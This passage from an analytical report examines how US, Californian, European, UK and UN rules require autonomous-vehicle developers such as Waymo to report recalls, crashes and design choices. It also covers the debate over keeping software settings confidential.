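The regulation applies to vehicles "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". That wording fits cars sold to customers better than a fleet that Waymo owns and operates, though Waymo has still filed reports. The larger gap is that a developer can change a threshold or a priority and file nothing if it does not consider the old behaviour a safety defect, unless NHTSA disagrees.

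### Three reports with a blank cause

Waymo left the cause box blank in its reports on school buses (25E084), flooded roads (26E026) and freeway construction zones (26E035). How much it explained elsewhere varied greatly.

| Report | Explanation of the fault | What Waymo left out |
|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | New predictions led the software to determine that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, so the car moved | How the predictions changed, and whether Waymo corrected them |
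| 26E026 | None beyond the behaviour: the car slowed for the water but did not stop | Why it did not stop, and which roads and weather Waymo then excluded |
| 26E035 | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Which fault caused which entry, and what the other hazards were |

The school bus report to NHTSA is by far the best of the three. Waymo named the feature, the software release that exposed the fault and the change that triggered it. Another developer could use that description to check its own cars for the same conflict. Waymo's flood report to NHTSA described the defect in one sentence about the cars' behaviour. A city official could not have learned from it whether a particular street was now off limits in heavy rain.

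The chronology in Waymo's construction-zone report is more specific than the description of the defect. Waymo wrote that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. It blamed wrong priorities, poor recognition or both only for the later entries in the Bay Area. Waymo also wrote that its safety committee had restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events", but did not describe the other events.

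Waymo submitted that report to NHTSA on 17 June 2026 and an amended version on 2 July. The two versions differ as follows:

| Part of the report | 17 June | 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the defect | Wrong priority, poor recognition or both | Unchanged |
| Cause | Blank | Blank |
| Chronology | Ends with the recall decision of 8 June | Unchanged |
| Remedy | Better performance in and around construction zones | Specific changes to recognition, priority, speed and remote assistance |
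| Schedule | An update once Waymo deploys a remedy | Software installed from 16 to 29 June |

Waymo amended the parts that the regulation required it to amend. The amended version, as NHTSA published it, explains the repair much better but adds nothing about the fault. In May, the committee had restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". Waymo began to resume that driving on 25 June, yet a week later its explanation still joined the possible causes with "and/or". Either Waymo had identified the causes and did not report them, or it resumed freeway driving without determining which of them were responsible.

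### What NHTSA had to request separately

NHTSA can demand more once it opens an investigation. On 3 December 2025, a week before Waymo filed its school bus report, NHTSA sent the company twelve requests. Among other things, it asked for:

- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- the criteria that the software or a remote agent uses to decide whether a car may pass one
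- any differences in the cars' approach between cities, with the reasons
- the exact software version in each incident, and the time at which the car requested help
- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, including any remote assistance
- the paths the software had planned and predicted, with an explanation of its decisions
- all relevant tests, with the measures and pass criteria
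- every relevant design change since 4 March 2020, with the reason for it, and those planned for the next 120 days
- the method for detecting and classifying stopped school buses
- Waymo's assessment of the causes and the failure mechanism

Outsiders need these facts to recognise a workaround. The first item would supply the missing denominator needed to calculate a violation rate. The history of design changes would show when Waymo changed a label or a priority, and why. The last item covers some of the same information as the box that Waymo left blank a week later.

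A company that does not answer fully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. For one violation, a 30-day delay could cost about $836,000, which is not much for a large developer. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

The public sees less of a company's answers than NHTSA does, because the company can claim that parts of them are confidential business information and supply a redacted version for release. The request also covered only one kind of behaviour at one company, and NHTSA had opened the investigation because a television station broadcast a video. Companies do not answer such questions about a relabelling that has not attracted attention.

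### Crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order currently requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

A company must report a crash within five days if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. For an automated driving system (ADS), the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. If the damage is below that amount, the company must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

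Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline kept company staff on call at weekends, although the agency's own follow-up often took several days. The agency estimates that reporting now takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The change probably loses little, since Cruise met short deadlines in 2023 with reports that omitted the dragging of a pedestrian.

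Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its ODD, and the narrative of the crash. These fields would help most in tracing a workaround. The version can show whether a crash followed a software change, and the ODD field can show whether an exclusion failed. The narrative would most likely contain any explanation of how the software labelled an object. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that companies do not have to report their fleet size or mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these data alone.

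The order does not cover traffic violations without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus incidents that led to its recall or when its vehicles entered closed lanes in autumn 2026, so the order did not require it to report these events.

A company's duties under the order also depend on what it knows. "Notice" of a crash includes information from any source, even if the company has not verified it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objects that this definition is too broad. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that it is too narrow, because a company that collects no crash data may never receive notice. Both objections have merit, since the order requires companies to act on almost any information they receive but does not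 require them to collect crash data.

Consumer Reports cites Ford, which collected data from its cars but learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a social media post and of another from investigators. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers to report crashes wherever they are technically able to monitor their cars. Manufacturers would then no longer benefit from not checking for crashes. NHTSA received 14 comments on extending the order and decided in May 2026 to leave it unchanged.

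### California's permits and police notices

The California DMV learns more than NHTSA does before a driverless car carries passengers, because the company needs a DMV permit. The application must describe the car's operational design domain (ODD), and the DMV publishes its broad limits, such as the approved areas and top speeds.

Under the older rules, companies testing in California reported collisions within ten days and filed an annual count of disengagements, or times when the automation switched off or a person took over. In the revised rules it completed in April 2026, the DMV shifts the emphasis to system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and asks applicants for a safety case. Reports of immobilised vehicles would cover an event like the San Francisco power cut, which crash reports could miss.

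Counts of hard braking need more care, because a workaround that a regulator might want to find can lower them. A developer that raises its braking threshold will report fewer hard stops, even if the car now misses more hazards.

The revised rules also let the DMV restrict a permit, for example by area, speed, weather or fleet size, without suspending it entirely. The DMV used this power in November 2026 to ban Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The public can learn from such a restriction which situation the DMV thinks the cars cannot handle, but not how the software fails.

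Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has allowed California police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. Police can issue one even if there was no crash, such as when a car drives past a loading school bus. However, an officer has to witness or investigate the violation, and the notice records what the car did but not why.

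### What no US rule makes public

None of these channels requires a developer to publish its software settings routinely. The public may learn of one because of a death, a recall or a well-placed question:

| Design choice | How the public might learn of it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Braking threshold | A crash investigation or a lawsuit | The threshold itself, and the false alarms and missed hazards it produces |
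| Delay before braking | A crash investigation, as with Uber's one-second hold | Any delay that has not contributed to a serious crash |
| Order of priorities | A recall report, as with Waymo's school bus defect | The rest of the order |
| ODD exclusion | A California permit, or a recall report | Exact roads, weather triggers and temporary limits |
| Relabelling with no crash or recall | A passenger's video, or a company's own announcement | Potentially everything |

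The table describes routine duties. NHTSA can still request any of this information if it has reason to investigate, but a successful suppression leaves few outward signs that would prompt an investigation.

Safety standards can require a car to avoid a stopped vehicle in an emergency braking test, but the manufacturer does not have to publish the confidence level at which its software brakes.

NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would accept reporting and public disclosure duties in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most companies. The National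 Safety Council wanted a mandatory programme instead.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, undergo an audit of its safety management, and demonstrate the system in tests. It must also monitor the vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authority. The original rules allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and the European Commission has planned to loosen that limit.

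Under European approval rules, the manufacturer submits a formal set of documents and keeps its more sensitive analysis, which the authority may inspect. An inspector could therefore examine a braking delay before the car goes on sale, but the public would not see it. The European system is better than the US one at catching a questionable design early, provided the inspector knows what to look for, but it gives outside researchers nothing like NHTSA's downloadable crash reports.

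The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicle drives. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds safety information it should provide, and senior managers can also be liable. The act provides for independent incident inspectors and requires the government to report publicly on how authorised vehicles perform.

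Most of this was not yet in operation in late 2026. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, with earlier passenger pilots under separate permits. The public reports could be useful if they include rates for particular situations, but a national average would have the same weakness as an overall injury record.

A UN working group has drafted a global regulation that combines a safety management audit, a safety case, tests and in-service monitoring. NHTSA requested US comments on one version of the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*. The responsible UN forum was due to vote in June 2026. If adopted then, the regulation would normally take effect around January 2027 in countries that use type approval. It would not bind American developers unless NHTSA made a US rule.

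Under all three systems, the regulator receives more information about the design than NHTSA routinely does, but developers do not have to publish their thresholds, delays or priorities.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Developers' best-known argument against disclosure is that such details are trade secrets. In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application requested under the state's public records law. The material included how Waymo handles emergencies and the conditions its cars can drive in. Waymo argued that competitors could learn from it, and the next month a judge let the company keep the material redacted.

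The argument against detailed disclosure has some merit. A developer may spend years finding settings that work, and a rival could copy a published table in an afternoon. Detailed disclosure might also discourage companies from writing frank internal analyses that lawyers could later use against them.

The carmakers' alliance focuses on cost and context. It argues that raw crash counts are misleading because nobody adjusts them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. This is true, but it supports publishing mileage as much as publishing fewer crashes.

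The alliance makes a better point about cost. NHTSA estimates that the labour for crash reporting will cost $2.4 million a year, or about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to cover. The alliance replies that manufacturers must also screen every crash they hear about, and that they submitted an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate rule. If screening each one took half an hour, a figure invented for illustration, it would add 9,000 hours a year and raise NHTSA's estimate by nearly half, though the total would still be modest for an industry of this size.

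The alliance also wants to end crash reports for driver assistance, arguing that NHTSA would still receive complaints and other reports. Those would be a poor substitute because, as NHTSA notes, its older early-warning reports are quarterly, depend on someone making a claim, and do not show whether a car had driver assistance.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. The survey included no question about whether companies should publish their software settings.

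The stronger argument for wider disclosure is that other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Ford's customers could have decided when to use BlueCruise if the manual had included the cut-off speed, but a child crossing in front of a bus cannot choose the software in an approaching robotaxi.

Developers could explain a car's behaviour without revealing how they achieved it. Ford could have stated that its cruise control does not brake for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 62 mph, and kept its detection methods secret. Waymo described the school bus conflict in two paragraphs without publishing any code, which suggests that a useful explanation can reveal little about the technology. Publishing the number of school buses its cars encounter would reveal even less.

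A duty to publish such descriptions would still need a limit, because developers change their software constantly and few people would read a notice about every change. A regulator could limit the duty to changes that affect when a car stops for people, school buses, emergency scenes or closed roads. Developers would then dispute which changes qualify, and the regulator would need access to the full list of changes to check their claims.
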